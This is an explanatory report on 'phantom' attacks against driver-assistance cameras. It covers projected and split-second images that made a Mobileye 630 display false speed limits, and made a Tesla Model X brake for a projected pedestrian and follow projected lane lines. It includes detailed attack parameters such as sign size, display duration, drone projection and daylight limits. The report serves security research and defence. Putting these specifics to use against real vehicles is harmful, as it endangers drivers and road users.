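# Projected phantom objects and split-second image attacks on driver-assistance systems

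## How driver-assistance cameras see the road, and what a phantom is

An advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS) warns the driver or controls a car's speed, braking or steering while a human remains responsible for the driving. Many of these systems depend on a camera behind the windscreen to find road signs, lane lines, vehicles and people. A phantom is a flat image of such an object, made by a projector or shown on a screen, that the system treats as real. The term comes from *Phantom of the ADAS*, by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, a project based at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel. The team showed that a commercial warning device issued notices about projected road signs and that a Tesla braked for a projected pedestrian.

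### From light to action

Small research vehicles turn camera images into movement in the fewest steps. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) describes one example. A camera takes 30 frames (still images) a second. Software keeps the bottom half of each frame, where the road is, and shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels. A neural network uses those pixels to calculate the two coordinates of the point on the road that the car should head for, and a controller converts the coordinates into steering and speed. None of these steps checks whether a line on the road is painted or projected. The network has about 33 milliseconds to process each frame, and the whole process must take less than 100 milliseconds to keep the car stable.

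Production cars use longer processing chains, in which the camera usually feeds an object detector, a model trained to find and label objects in images. For each frame, the detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a label such as "stop sign" or "pedestrian" and a score for how well the contents fit the label. Engineers set a threshold, and the system discards boxes that score below it. In *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), a collection of street images from 31 European cities with hand-drawn boxes around the people, detectors with a lower threshold find more of the real people but also report more people who are not there.

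One frame is weak evidence, so tracking software links the boxes across several frames and keeps an object for a while if the detector loses it. This removes some false detections. For example, a post lined up with a distant window may briefly resemble a person, but the resemblance disappears as the car moves. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* cites earlier work in which tracking cut false detections by up to 37%. A picture on a wall or a screen gives tracking fewer clues that it is a false detection, because all its parts lie on one surface and move together.

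Ordinary tracking keeps an object in memory for about three seconds at most. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent production cars and found that most kept traffic signs in memory for much longer. They showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they passed its position. To hide a real sign from such a car, an attacker must succeed at every moment when the camera could detect it, whereas a false sign has to be detected only once. The shortest display in the test was one second, so the result does not show how these cars would respond to an image that lasts a tenth of a second.

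Many cars also combine camera data with radar, LiDAR (which measures distance with laser light) or ultrasonic data to identify what is around them, a step called sensor fusion. Prediction software then estimates where each object will go, planning software picks a manoeuvre, and control software carries it out. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, trace how false readings pass through these steps. To affect the car's driving, a false reading has to dominate the fusion step. Tracking may then turn an intermittent error into a steady one, but the car brakes hard only if the false object is close or is predicted to be. Fusion helps less with signs and lane lines than with obstacles, since radar cannot read a speed limit. Even with obstacles it can fail, as when the Tesla braked for the projected pedestrian despite having radar and ultrasonic sensors.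 Some newer systems replace most of these steps with a single network that drives directly from sensor data. The survey leaves those systems out, and this description fits them only loosely.

Driver-assistance systems respond differently to what their cameras detect, depending on the car. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, classifies these systems by level of automation. A level 0 system gives momentary help, such as a warning or an emergency intervention. A level 1 system continuously controls either speed or steering, and a level 2 system controls both. The driver remains fully responsible at all three levels. The Mobileye 630, a camera unit that issues warnings and notices, is level 0, and a Tesla Model X with Autopilot engaged is level 2. A false speed-limit sign in front of the Mobileye unit produces a wrong notice, which the driver can ignore. A false obstacle in front of the Tesla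 can slow the car before the driver understands what is happening.

Phantoms can cause false alarms, which makers of driver-assistance systems can tolerate less than missed detections because the human driver remains responsible. According to *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, a driver-assistance product may miss about one person in ten and still be acceptable, as long as its false alarm rate is essentially zero.

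### Phantoms and split-second phantoms

Nassi and colleagues define a phantom as a "depthless visual object" that deceives a driver-assistance system into treating it as real. An attacker makes one from a picture of a real thing, such as a pedestrian, car, truck, motorcycle or traffic sign. The team's earlier definition, which Paganini (2020) reproduced on a security news site in *Phantom of the ADAS*, also included lanes. Lanes belong on the list because a false lane line can move a car sideways, but the word "depthless" fits them awkwardly. A lack of depth distinguishes a projected pedestrian from a real one, but does little to distinguish a projected lane line from a painted one because both are flat.

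In a phantom attack, an attacker uses a phantom to make a car display a false notice, brake suddenly or turn. Researchers call this a creation attack because it makes the system detect an object that is not there.

In a split-second phantom attack, the image appears so briefly that a human driver is likely to miss it. The realistic range is a tenth to half of a second, although Nassi and colleagues speak loosely of "a few milliseconds". A single frame lasts about 42 milliseconds at 24 frames a second, and the team's own examples run longer. One advertisement contained a phantom for 125 milliseconds, about three such frames. The advertisement that Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *Demo*, played to a Tesla contained a stop sign in nine consecutive frames, which the team gives as 500 milliseconds.

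A split-second image works because a driver watching the car ahead may never look at the corner of a billboard, while the detector processes the whole of every frame it receives. A system that must respond to a sign in time also cannot wait several seconds to confirm it.

### Why a picture is enough

An object detector learns from images in which people have drawn boxes around objects and named them. Training adjusts the model until its own boxes and labels match the human ones. The Ben-Gurion researchers argue that the trained model is essentially a feature matcher that responds to outline, edges, geometry and colour. A projected stop sign has all of these. The training images included no projections labelled as fake, so nothing in training taught the model to distinguish a projection from a real object. Nassi and colleagues therefore don't call the failure a bug, because it results from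 what the model had the chance to learn, not from a coding error that an extra line could fix.

Their simplest example involves no attacker. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, draws boxes around the people in street advertisements and labels them as pedestrians. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* provides independent evidence of this on a much larger scale. Its annotators labeled posters of people and reflections in shop windows as a separate class, which made it possible to count how often a detector mistook them for real pedestrians. These images, along with clothes, were a main source of false detections for the best detector in the benchmark, a version of Faster R-CNN. Raising the score threshold reduced the total number of false detections but increased the share that came from posters and reflections, because the detector gave them high scores.

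These results fit the training-data explanation but do not prove it for commercial products. Carmakers and their suppliers keep their models closed, so outsiders can only infer from a car's behaviour what its detector has learned. The benchmark paper suggests training with posters and reflections as extra classes, as the explanation implies, but does not test this remedy.

### Ordinary pictures and computed patterns

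A phantom is an unaltered picture of an object, which a person would identify as the same thing the detector does. Phantoms are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which have a longer history in machine-learning research. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered by calculation so that a model gets it wrong. The standard method is to work out how a small change to each pixel would raise the model's error, then shift the pixels in that direction, often over many rounds. To a person, the result may look like faint noise or a patch of odd colours. Phantoms require no such calculation. Nguyen and colleagues write that they "exploit the model's intended functionality rather than its vulnerabilities".

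Nguyen and colleagues compared phantom and computed attacks on a robot car that drives at one to two metres a second with a single camera and no defences. Over ten trials of each attack, projected lane lines shifted the steering value by 0.27 on average, while a pattern computed in ten rounds shifted it by 0.42. Processing time stayed close to normal during the phantom attack but rose by 3,360% during the computed one, largely because the researchers ran the calculation on the car's own processor. Monitoring processor load would not reveal a phantom attack, since the computer is doing its usual work on an ordinary-looking image.

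Projectors can also be used for hiding attacks, which make a system miss an object that is there. In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021) calculated patterns to fool particular detectors and projected them onto a real stop sign. In dim conditions, the detectors missed the sign in up to 99% of camera frames. Unlike a phantom, this attack requires a calculated pattern.

That dependence can make attacks fail on real cars. Wang and colleagues took three published sticker attacks, computed the patterns on publicly available models and tried them on their four production cars. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and model, 28 had no effect. This is a success rate of 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for patterns moved between models. A phantom should transfer better between systems, because any working sign detector has to respond to the shape and colours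 of a stop sign. But comparing the stickers with phantoms is not quite fair, because the stickers were supposed to hide signs, and the long sign memory in three of these cars makes hiding a sign harder than making one appear.

### What an attacker needs

The attacker needs a picture and a way to display it within the camera's view, either a projector or control of a screen. Nassi and colleagues put the cost of the equipment at a few hundred dollars. The attacker doesn't need access to the car or skill in machine learning or radio. The attack also requires no knowledge of the model's inner workings, which makes it a black-box attack (a white-box attacker would have that knowledge). Someone who puts stickers on a sign has to walk up to it and leave material behind for investigators. A projection leaves no object at the scene, although a dashboard camera may have recorded it.

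The team's comparison with earlier attacks somewhat overstates the advantages of phantoms. The team lists full knowledge of the model as a requirement of those attacks, but Lovisotto and colleagues computed patterns on public models that also worked against Google's closed image-recognition service in up to 100% of cases. The billboard experiment also doesn't fully support the claim that phantoms work remotely. The researchers propose hacking a billboard or flying a projector on a drone, but for the Tesla test they put a television on a campus road.

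Daylight limits projected phantoms because a projector can only add light to a surface, so its image fades as the surroundings get brighter. Lovisotto and colleagues give the example of a projector that reproduces an image well in an office, at about 500 lux of ambient light, but can hardly make it visible outdoors on a sunny day, at about 18,000 lux. Roadside screens avoid most of this problem because they are bright enough to read by day.

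### True and false positive rates

Several proposed defences add a phantom detector, a second model that checks what the object detector has found and rejects whatever it classifies as a picture. Its true positive rate is the share of phantoms it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of real objects it wrongly rejects. These false positives are real signs or people that the car may then ignore, unlike an object detector's false positives, which are objects that are not there, including successful phantoms.

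Suppose testers show a phantom detector 200 phantoms and 10,000 real signs, and it rejects 190 of the phantoms and 20 of the real signs. Its true positive rate is 190/200, or 0.95, and its false positive rate is 20/10,000, or 0.002. Even this low false positive rate matters, because phantoms are rare on ordinary roads. At these rates, a car that passed 10,000 real signs and one phantom would reject about 20 real signs and have a 95% chance of rejecting the phantom. Ignoring a stop sign can be worse than stopping needlessly, so a true positive rate means little without the corresponding false positive rate. Nassi and colleagues therefore report how many phantoms their detector catches when it rejects no real signs.

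## Speed-limit signs projected at a Mobileye unit, 2019

A year before *Phantom of the ADAS* appeared, members of the same Ben-Gurion group tested how much a projected road sign could differ from a real one and still fool a commercial product. *MobilBye* (Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues, 2019) describes their tests on the Mobileye 630 PRO, a unit that owners could add to an ordinary car. Earlier researchers had mostly computed patterns to fool models they had trained themselves. The Ben-Gurion team doubted that an attacker needed anything so complicated, and projected plain pictures of speed-limit signs without knowing how the unit worked internally. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector* (Nassi, Nassi and colleagues, 2021) presented the same results again at a security workshop.

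The unit consists of a camera on the windscreen below the rear-view mirror and a small display in front of the driver. It warns of collisions, short following distances and lane departures, and it reads road signs. The only part of the car it can operate is the high beam, and that feature is optional. The experiments tested only its sign reading.

According to Mobileye's user manual, when the unit reads a speed-limit sign, it displays a large icon of the sign for one second, then shrinks it to a small reminder at the side. The driver can also turn on a speeding alert, which is off by default. It flashes the sign when the car exceeds the most recently detected limit by a margin the driver chooses, between 5 and 30 km/h.

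For the main experiments, the researchers projected a sign onto the middle of a white screen and drove a Renault Captur fitted with the unit straight towards it at about 25 km/h. They varied one property at a time and noted what the display showed. The white screen made the attack easier because such screens are designed to give the best possible image. Lovisotto and colleagues warn that a projection looks very different on other materials and colours.

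### Size, outline and colour

The researchers ran the size experiment five times, with a different diameter each time. The unit did not detect signs less than 16 cm across, but it detected larger ones at distances from about 5 to 16 metres. At 25 km/h, a car covers 16 metres in 2.3 seconds and 5 metres in 0.7 seconds, so the unit detected some signs very late.

A sign 16 cm wide is much smaller than the real stop sign that Lovisotto and colleagues bought for their experiments, which was 60 cm wide. In a single camera image, however, a small sign nearby can look the same as a large one farther away. A 16 cm disc at 5 metres fills as much of the picture as a 60 cm disc at about 19 metres. The lower limit therefore probably reflects how many pixels the sign covered, with no check on its true size. A system that also measured the distance to the sign could tell that it was much too small to be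 genuine.

Detection depended heavily on the sign's outline. When the team changed a speed-limit sign's shape to a triangle, a rectangle, a pentagon, a hexagon, a star, an arrow and an irregular polygon, the unit detected none of the seven.

After checking that the unit recognised a projected sign in its true colours, the researchers projected the same sign in several false colour schemes, including one in black and white. The unit recognised all of them. They concluded that it uses only a sign's shape. That is slightly too strong, because the unit also had to read the digits, but it seems to need only the outline and the number. The group's later account of object detectors lists colour among the features they respond to, which does not fit this device.

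Mobileye has not published the reason for this tolerance of inaccurate colours. It may exist because dusk, street lamps and fading paint change the colours of real signs, and a system that required the correct red would miss some of them. The tolerance also means that an attacker who uses a weak projector, or projects onto a tinted wall, does not have to reproduce a sign's colours accurately.

### The effect of daylight

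A projector can only add light, so the bright parts of a projected sign receive the ambient light (A) plus the projector's light (P), while the dark parts receive only the ambient light. The bright parts are therefore (A + P)/A times as bright as the dark ones. The projector in the example from Lovisotto and colleagues puts 2,000 lux on a square metre, which gives a ratio of 2,500/500, or 5, in the office, but only 20,000/18,000, or about 1.1, outdoors on the sunny day.

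The Ben-Gurion team tested the Mobileye unit with 20 drives for every hour of the day and counted a drive as a success if the unit recognised the projected sign. The attack worked at all hours, but best in the evening and at night. According to *Signs from above*, an Ars Technica news report on the experiments, the team's chart covers light levels from roughly twilight to noon on a cloudy day, and the attack remained reasonably likely to succeed even in fairly bright conditions. Although the drives covered every hour, the chart does not extend to full midday sun, where the attack should be hardest according to the calculation above.

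Twenty drives give only a rough estimate of the success rate for any one hour. If the unit recognised the sign in 10 of 20 drives, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The broad difference between day and night is more reliable than differences from one hour to the next. The researchers say a better projector might have raised the daytime rates.

Other projection attacks weaken at lower levels of ambient light. Lovisotto and colleagues projected a pattern onto a stop sign to hide it from models that recognize traffic signs. Against one model, the attack succeeded in 99.96% of frames at 120 lux, 57% at 300 lux and 13% at 600 lux. A second model still missed the sign in 69% of frames at 600 lux. The team judged that during the day the attack would work only below about 400 lux, roughly the light at sunrise or sunset under a clear sky. *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection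 Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives the same limit for patterns projected onto solid objects such as parked cars and traffic cones.

Noon on a cloudy day is well above 400 lux, so the Mobileye result needs explaining. The Mobileye unit had to recognise the projected speed limit only once, whereas a hiding attack has to keep working throughout the approach. The projection surface was also a white screen, which reflects every colour, unlike a red stop sign. Daylight washes out a projection's colours, which ruins a pattern that depends on particular shades. The colour experiment suggests this mattered less for the Mobileye unit, which accepted signs in any colours as long as it could make out the circle and the digits. No one has tested these explanations separately.

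### How briefly the sign can appear

The researchers then projected the sign for shorter times. The unit produced a notice when the sign appeared for 100 milliseconds, but not when it appeared for less. Power Systems Design's *Researchers Fool Autonomous Vehicles with Phantom Images* reported that the same group later showed signs in billboard advertisements for 125 milliseconds.

Nassi and colleagues suggest that shorter displays failed because of the camera's frame rate, which they do not give. At 24 frames a second, an image shown for 90 or 100 milliseconds would fill one whole frame and sometimes two, so the frame rate alone would not explain the failures. Either the camera takes only around ten pictures a second, or the unit waits for a second or third frame to confirm a sign before showing it. This confirmation would have delayed the attack by less than a tenth of a second.

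A car travelling at 25 km/h moves about 70 cm in the 100 milliseconds that the image lasts. Its view of a sign several metres ahead hardly changes, so the unit has little chance to detect that the sign lies flat on a wall or a screen. According to the manual, the unit displays an icon for one second, ten times as long as the image, and then a small reminder that stays on. A driver who glances at the display after the projector has gone dark sees a speed limit but has no sign on the road to compare it with.

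Ars Technica wrote that many people would miss a sign shown for 100 milliseconds. That is likely, but the researchers tested only the device, not what drivers noticed. In the 2021 paper, Nassi and colleagues proposed projecting signs in near-infrared light, which some camera sensors record but people cannot see.

### Speed limits that do not exist

In the last experiment on the screen, the researchers projected 21 numbers that do not appear on real speed-limit signs. The unit's display showed a speed limit for six of them.

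| Number on the projected sign | Speed limit on the display |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
| 69 | 60 |
| 71 | 70 |
| 88 | 80 |
| 180 and 190 | 110 |
| 0 to 4, 6 to 9, 27, 43, 150, 160, 170 and 200 | None |

The misreadings make sense if the unit compares each sign with a fixed list. A typical classifier, the part of a vision system that names what is in an image, calculates a score for every sign on its list and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The usual formula, softmax, gives sign i a share of exp(zi) / (exp(z1) + … + exp(zn)), where z1 to zn are the scores. Because 69 is not on the list, a classifier shown a sign that reads 69 divides the full total among other signs.

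Suppose a classifier can output only 60, 70 or 80. A projected 69 might receive scores of 3, 1 and 1 for these speeds, which softmax converts to shares of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The classifier would then output 60 with apparently high confidence. A projected 27 might score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, giving shares of 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29. The classifier would still output 60, because without any further step it assigns one of the three speeds to every picture, however odd.

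The Mobileye unit ignored 15 of the 21 signs, so it must have some further step. It may discard answers below a threshold (in the example, a threshold of 0.7 would keep the 69 and drop the 27), or it may have a separate category for things that are not speed limits. Either would fit the table, and Mobileye's design is not public. The researchers write that the system classifies incorrect signs as similar ones instead of ignoring them, but their results show this for only five of the numbers. A sixth, 5, appeared on the display unchanged, so it was evidently already on the unit's list. *bAdvertisement* (2022) reports that the same model of unit recognises 30 km/h signs but not 35 km/h signs, which also suggests a fixed list.

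"Nearest" here seems to mean nearest in appearance. The unit read 69 as 60 and 88 as 80, although 70 and 90 are numerically closer. Both readings keep the first digit and replace the second with a 0, which is rounded like a 9 or an 8. The reading of 180 as 110 similarly keeps the first and last digits. Resemblance does not explain every result, however. The unit read 71 as 70, although a 1 looks nothing like a 0, and it ignored 160 and 170, which resemble 110 about as much as 180 does. The table gives only one result for each number, and a second drive past the same sign might have produced a different one.

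The unit may make these errors because it has to accept imperfect matches to read a 60 that is dirty or partly hidden by a twig, and a clean 69 is also an imperfect match for 60. The correction also hides a clue that something is wrong. A driver who saw a limit of 88 on a wall would suspect a prank, but the display shows an ordinary 80.

### The road test

The team then tested the attack in an urban area with a 30 km/h limit, on what Ars Technica describes as a narrow university street. They mounted a portable projector on a drone and projected a speed-limit sign onto a nearby building as the Renault drove past. The unit's display changed to 90 km/h.

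This test did without the white screen, the most artificial feature of the earlier experiments, and showed that the projector did not need a fixed support. A simple check could have caught the unit's error, since a limit of 90 makes no sense on a street with a limit of 30. The unit evidently made no such check, or gave it less weight than the image. The researchers proposed digitally signed road signs and a shared map of sign locations as remedies.

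The test shows that the attack can work. The researchers report one success at one place and do not give the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown. They also do not report combining difficult conditions, such as projecting a 100-millisecond sign from a drone or a brief sign at midday. Either combination could fail even though the unit accepted brief signs and daytime signs separately.

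### From a false notice to a dangerous one

The unit cannot control the car's speed, so a false 90 on the display is dangerous only if the driver believes it. A driver on a narrow street has good reasons to doubt it. The manual tells drivers to rely on their own judgement and states that Mobileye does not guarantee accurate detection of signs.

A projected sign could also interfere with the speeding alert, which follows the most recent sign the unit has read. If a driver has set the alert to a margin of 20 km/h, it flashes above 50 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. A projected 90 would raise that threshold to 110 until the unit read another sign or dropped the false one, so the driver would lose the warning even without believing the projected limit. A projected 5 would make the alert flash at ordinary speeds. These effects follow from the manual's description, but the researchers did not test them.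 They would affect only drivers who had turned the alert on.

The car's slow speed also limits the results. At 90 km/h, a car covers 16 metres, the greatest detection distance in the experiments, in about 0.6 seconds, which leaves the camera far fewer frames than it had at 25 km/h. A larger sign from the same projector would be visible from farther away but dimmer. The experiments also included no printed signs under the same conditions for comparison, so it is hard to say how much of the daytime failure came from the projection and how much from the unit's ordinary misses.

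All the numbers come from one model, the Mobileye 630, tested in one car. In March 2024, Mobileye announced that it was closing the division that sold such add-on units because carmakers increasingly build driver assistance into new vehicles. The company counted about 170 million vehicles with its technology by the end of 2023, but the 16 cm and 100-millisecond limits cannot be assumed to apply to them, since newer systems may use different cameras and software. Mobileye saw no flaw in the 630's response to the projected signs.

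## Pedestrians and lane lines projected in front of a Tesla, 2020

A false sign could only make the Mobileye unit display a wrong number. The Ben-Gurion researchers next tested a Tesla Model X, which can brake and steer by itself. The car had HW 2.5, then the newest version of Tesla's Autopilot hardware. They projected a pedestrian, a car and lane lines in front of it, and the Tesla treated all three as real. Nassi and colleagues published the results in January 2020.

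In the Tesla tests, an assistant stood at the side of the road and held the projector. The researchers had flown one on a drone for their Mobileye road test, but drone laws prevented them from doing so again, according to *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, an Ars Technica article that Ben-Gurion University reposted. However, Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* describes drones projecting the images, and *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) mentions lane lines projected from a drone at a Tesla Model S. The difference matters because the researchers list remote operation among the main dangers of phantoms.

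### A pedestrian on the asphalt

The team closed a road with permission from the local authorities, set the Tesla's cruise control to 18 mph (29 km/h) and drove towards a projected pedestrian. The car registered a person ahead and braked automatically, slowing to 14 mph (23 km/h).

The figure lay flat on the asphalt, and Nassi told Threatpost that the team had to distort it so that it would look upright to the car's camera. This effect works only from certain viewpoints. Suppose a camera is 1.4 metres above the road and the picture covers 5 metres of asphalt, starting d metres ahead. To the camera, the picture looks like an upright figure 1.4 × 5/(d + 5) metres tall, which is 28 cm from 20 metres away and 70 cm from 5 metres away. A real pedestrian's height stays the same as a car approaches, so a system that measured the figure's height over time could detect the difference. The Tesla either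 made no such check or braked despite the result.

The car slowed only mildly, from 18 to 14 mph. That removes about 40% of its kinetic energy, but a car at 14 mph can still injure a pedestrian. The published account does not explain why the slowing ended there. The picture may have stopped resembling a person at close range, or the driver may have ended the test. WIRED's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot* reported that the team made a Tesla stop for a pedestrian that appeared for a fraction of a second. The researchers themselves reported a slowdown, and the timing measurements they published for the Tesla concern stop signs. The slowdown is a single result at one low speed, so it shows that the car can brake for a projection but not how often it does.

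There is less evidence about the projected car. Nassi and colleagues published an image of a projection that the Tesla registered as a real vehicle, which shows that the detector's error extends from people to vehicles. They do not report whether the Tesla changed speed or direction.

### Why lane lines are a separate problem

In the third test, the team projected lane lines that veered towards the other side of the road. Autopilot followed them, and the Tesla crossed the yellow line into the lane for oncoming traffic. The driver then braked and took over. The researchers give no figures for the car's speed or how far it moved sideways. The lane test was prominent in the January 2020 version of their paper, but in the abstract of the November 2020 conference version, Nassi and colleagues mention only the pedestrian and the road signs.

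Brightness alone also does not distinguish a painted line from a projected one. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) uses a classical model in which the brightness of each point in an image equals the light that falls on it, L, multiplied by the share of that light the surface reflects, R. Paint makes a line visible by raising R and a projector does so by raising L, but the camera records only the product of the two.

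Suppose asphalt reflects 10% of the light and white paint reflects 50%. Under a 10-lux street lamp, the asphalt has a brightness of 10 × 0.1 = 1 and the paint has a brightness of 10 × 0.5 = 5. A projector that adds 40 lux to a strip of bare asphalt raises its brightness to (10 + 40) × 0.1 = 5, the same as the paint. The projected line matches paint at night, but daylight washes it out, as it does a projected sign.

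A lane detector may also detect a lane from very faint markings. In *Too Good to Be Safe*, Jing, Tang and colleagues examined a Tesla Model S with the same HW 2.5 hardware. They compared the camera images entering its lane-detection software with the lanes it detected, and searched for the least noticeable markings that would produce a clear false lane. They then put matching stickers on the ground, and the car followed them in auto-steer mode. The team attributed this to the detector being too sensitive, and explicitly not to it being too weak for its job. Such sensitivity is useful because real lines are often worn or broken. The Ben-Gurion group explains the success of projected objects differently, attributing it to training images that contained no fakes. A detector trained to recognise projected lines might still accept a few faint stickers.

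Jing and colleagues dismissed projected lines as effective only in the dark and easy for a driver to notice. Their stickers avoid both problems, but they had to reverse-engineer the car's software to find the right pattern, which is unnecessary for projected lines. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* compares drawn or projected lines with the "dirty road patch", a printed sheet that resembles a dirty road repair and carries a pattern computed with full knowledge of the target model. In the researchers' experience, false lines are less effective than the patch, but they consider the weakness more severe because false lines are so easy to deploy.

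False lane lines made of light can also work in daylight. For the shadow attack, the researchers let sunlight through gaps in a roadside canopy, so that bright strips appeared inside its shadow. The surrounding shade made the strips stand out. In a real-world test, a car fitted with a Comma 3X, an add-on driver-assistance device, left its lane and hit a barrier. In a separate study under simulated driving conditions, 83.6% of participants failed to notice the strips. Software that tracked lines from frame to frame prevented 58.5% to 68.0% of the cases in which the system would otherwise have accepted a false lane. The strips are closely related to phantoms but are not a pure example, because the researchers used a search program to choose their shape and position.

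A car also has no easy cautious response to a lane line that may be false. Slowing down for a doubtful pedestrian detection is safe in most traffic, but when a lane line is doubtful the car still has to steer, and it can leave its lane by ignoring a real line or by following a false one. It can return control to the driver, but the driver needs time to take over.

### Lane patterns on a test track, 2026

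In the Tesla test, a production car crossed a line, but the test included no measurement of the steering. Nguyen and colleagues reported steering measurements in 2026 from a much simpler vehicle, the Yahboom X3, a small camera-only research robot with wheels that let it move in any direction. Its processing chain was the first example in this report of how images become movement.

In each 13-second run, the vehicle followed the track normally for five seconds, and then a projector added false lane lines to the surface for the remaining eight. The researchers kept the artificial lighting within 5% of a constant level and repeated the test ten times. They also recorded ten runs with no attack to get an average steering value for normal driving. They measured the attack's effect as steering deviation, the absolute difference between the steering value in each attacked frame and that average.

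The deviation averaged 0.274 with the projected lines, about 15 times the 0.018 in normal driving. The team also tested the same vehicle against several digital attacks, in which the attacker already controls the car's software or its network connection.

| Interference | Where it acts | Mean steering deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.018 |
| Camera frames delayed | Software or network | 0.067 |
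| Camera frames dropped | Software or network | 0.083 |
| Random noise added to the image | Software | 0.196 |
| Pattern computed in one step | Software | 0.272 |
| Projected lane lines | Road surface | 0.274 |
| Image replaced with an artificial road | Software | 0.342 |
| Pattern computed in ten rounds | Software | 0.419 |
| Steering output overwritten | Software | 0.723 |

The projected lines had almost exactly the same effect as the one-step pattern. To apply that pattern, an attacker must know the model's inner workings and be able to alter images inside the car. Projecting lines requires neither. The digital attacks with larger effects replaced the network's input, recalculated the disturbance repeatedly or bypassed the network. Overwriting the steering output had the largest average effect, but its standard deviation, 0.708, was nearly as large as the average.

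Small differences in the table mean little. For the projected lines, the standard deviation across the ten trials was 0.125. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.274 ± 2.26 × 0.125/√10, or roughly 0.18 to 0.36. The interval in the paper is narrower, at 0.226 to 0.322. With the wider interval, even the gap between the projection and the ten-round pattern is uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the attacks by severity, because the attacks target different parts of the system.

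Steering deviation is also only an indirect measure of danger. It is calculated from a coordinate in the camera image, so 0.274 does not convert into degrees or centimetres, and the team did not measure the vehicle's actual path or count how often it left its lane. The vehicle moved at one to two metres a second on a track with steady light, and its network was trained on that same kind of track, so it had little in common with a Tesla on a road at night. The experiment does show that the effect is repeatable, which a single filmed drive cannot do. It also confirms that a phantom can work without an object detector, because false lines changed the steering of a network that never labels anything as a lane line.

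### The makers' replies

The Ben-Gurion group reported its findings to Mobileye and Tesla in emails sent from early May to October 2019, through the companies' bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for reporting security faults. Neither company accepted that the researchers had found a vulnerability.

In the researchers' account, which Threatpost published, Mobileye replied that there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw, and nothing of interest", because the 630 had seen an image of a street sign and that was good enough. In a July 2019 report, an Ars Technica journalist used nearly the same words to summarize a conference call with senior Mobileye executives, so the phrasing may be the journalist's, although the position is the company's. The reply concerned the projected speed limits, not the Tesla tests.

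Mobileye also objected to the word "spoofing", which its executives on the call reserved for inputs that a person would not be expected to recognise as an attack. That definition excludes a speed limit projected on a wall for several seconds, since most drivers would see that something was odd. It arguably includes a sign that appears for 100 milliseconds, because a driver who never notices the sign cannot recognise it as an attack. The company's objection is therefore weakest for the split-second attack, which the same group had already demonstrated on the same device.

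The executives defended this level of image recognition for semi-autonomous cars too, provided that other inputs such as GPS could limit the effect of a false image. Ars Technica agreed that layers of protection are sensible but doubted their value if several are weak.

Tesla set the findings aside for a different reason, declining to comment on how a car would behave after "manual modifications to the internal configuration". The researchers had switched on an experimental stop-sign feature, which Tesla later removed from its software. They answered that the feature played no part in the braking or lane tests, and that they had left the stop-sign demonstration out of the paper because it used the feature. If so, Tesla's reply addressed only that demonstration and none of the results in the paper.

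Tesla sent a second reply in October 2020, after the group had tested one of its newer cars with a stop sign in a billboard advertisement. This time the company wrote that Autopilot is meant for a fully attentive driver who has hands on the wheel and is ready to take over. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, responded in an email to WIRED that people do not use the feature that way, so the threat needs a remedy regardless of Tesla's warnings.

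### A flaw or a reasonable reaction?

Nassi and colleagues, like Mobileye, reject the word "bug", although they call the problem a fundamental flaw that comes from the models' training. The two sides disagree about whether a sign reader's job is to find images of signs, which the Mobileye unit did correctly, or to tell the driver the speed limit, which it failed to do because a picture on a wall does not set one.

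The training explanation accounts for the Tesla's camera software labelling a projection as a person, but not for the car's decision to brake when its radar and ultrasonic sensors had presumably found nothing there. The researchers attribute that decision to a probable "better safe than sorry" policy, under which a detection by the camera alone is enough to make the car brake. They inferred the policy from the car's behaviour, and Tesla has not confirmed it.

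The policy makes the Ars Technica objection persuasive. *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot* calls the research important but does not accept Nassi's "spin", on the grounds that the car mostly responded "pretty reasonably and well". A car that slows by 4 mph when it detects a possible person is doing what a careful driver would do.

A simple calculation supports this. Let p be the probability that the figure ahead is a real person, H the harm of hitting one and B the harm of braking for nothing. Braking is better when pH > (1 − p)B, which is equivalent to p > B/(B + H). If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as a needless slowdown, the car should brake whenever p exceeds about 0.1%, so it should slow down even if its software estimates a 99% probability that the figure is a projection.

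The calculation assumes that B is small, which is fair when false alarms occur at random, because most will happen with no one close behind. An attacker, however, can choose the moment, and may wait until a lorry is following closely or the road is wet. If a needless stop at that moment is a tenth as bad as hitting a pedestrian, braking makes sense only when p exceeds about 9%. An attacker can therefore make a car that always applies the 0.1% rule brake when it should not, even though each response may be defensible given the information the car had.

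*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) illustrates how much the setting matters, although it used mirrors to fool LiDAR instead of a projector to fool a camera. The mirrors created obstacles that were not there, and the test vehicle began its obstacle-stop procedure in every successful attack. Late detection led to an emergency stop. With early detection, the vehicle could halt for no visible reason in a live traffic lane. Flickering detection could make it alternate between braking and moving on, which other road users would struggle to predict. The Tesla's drop of 4 mph on an empty road was far milder than any of these, and nobody has shown that the projected pedestrian would cause an emergency stop at higher speed.

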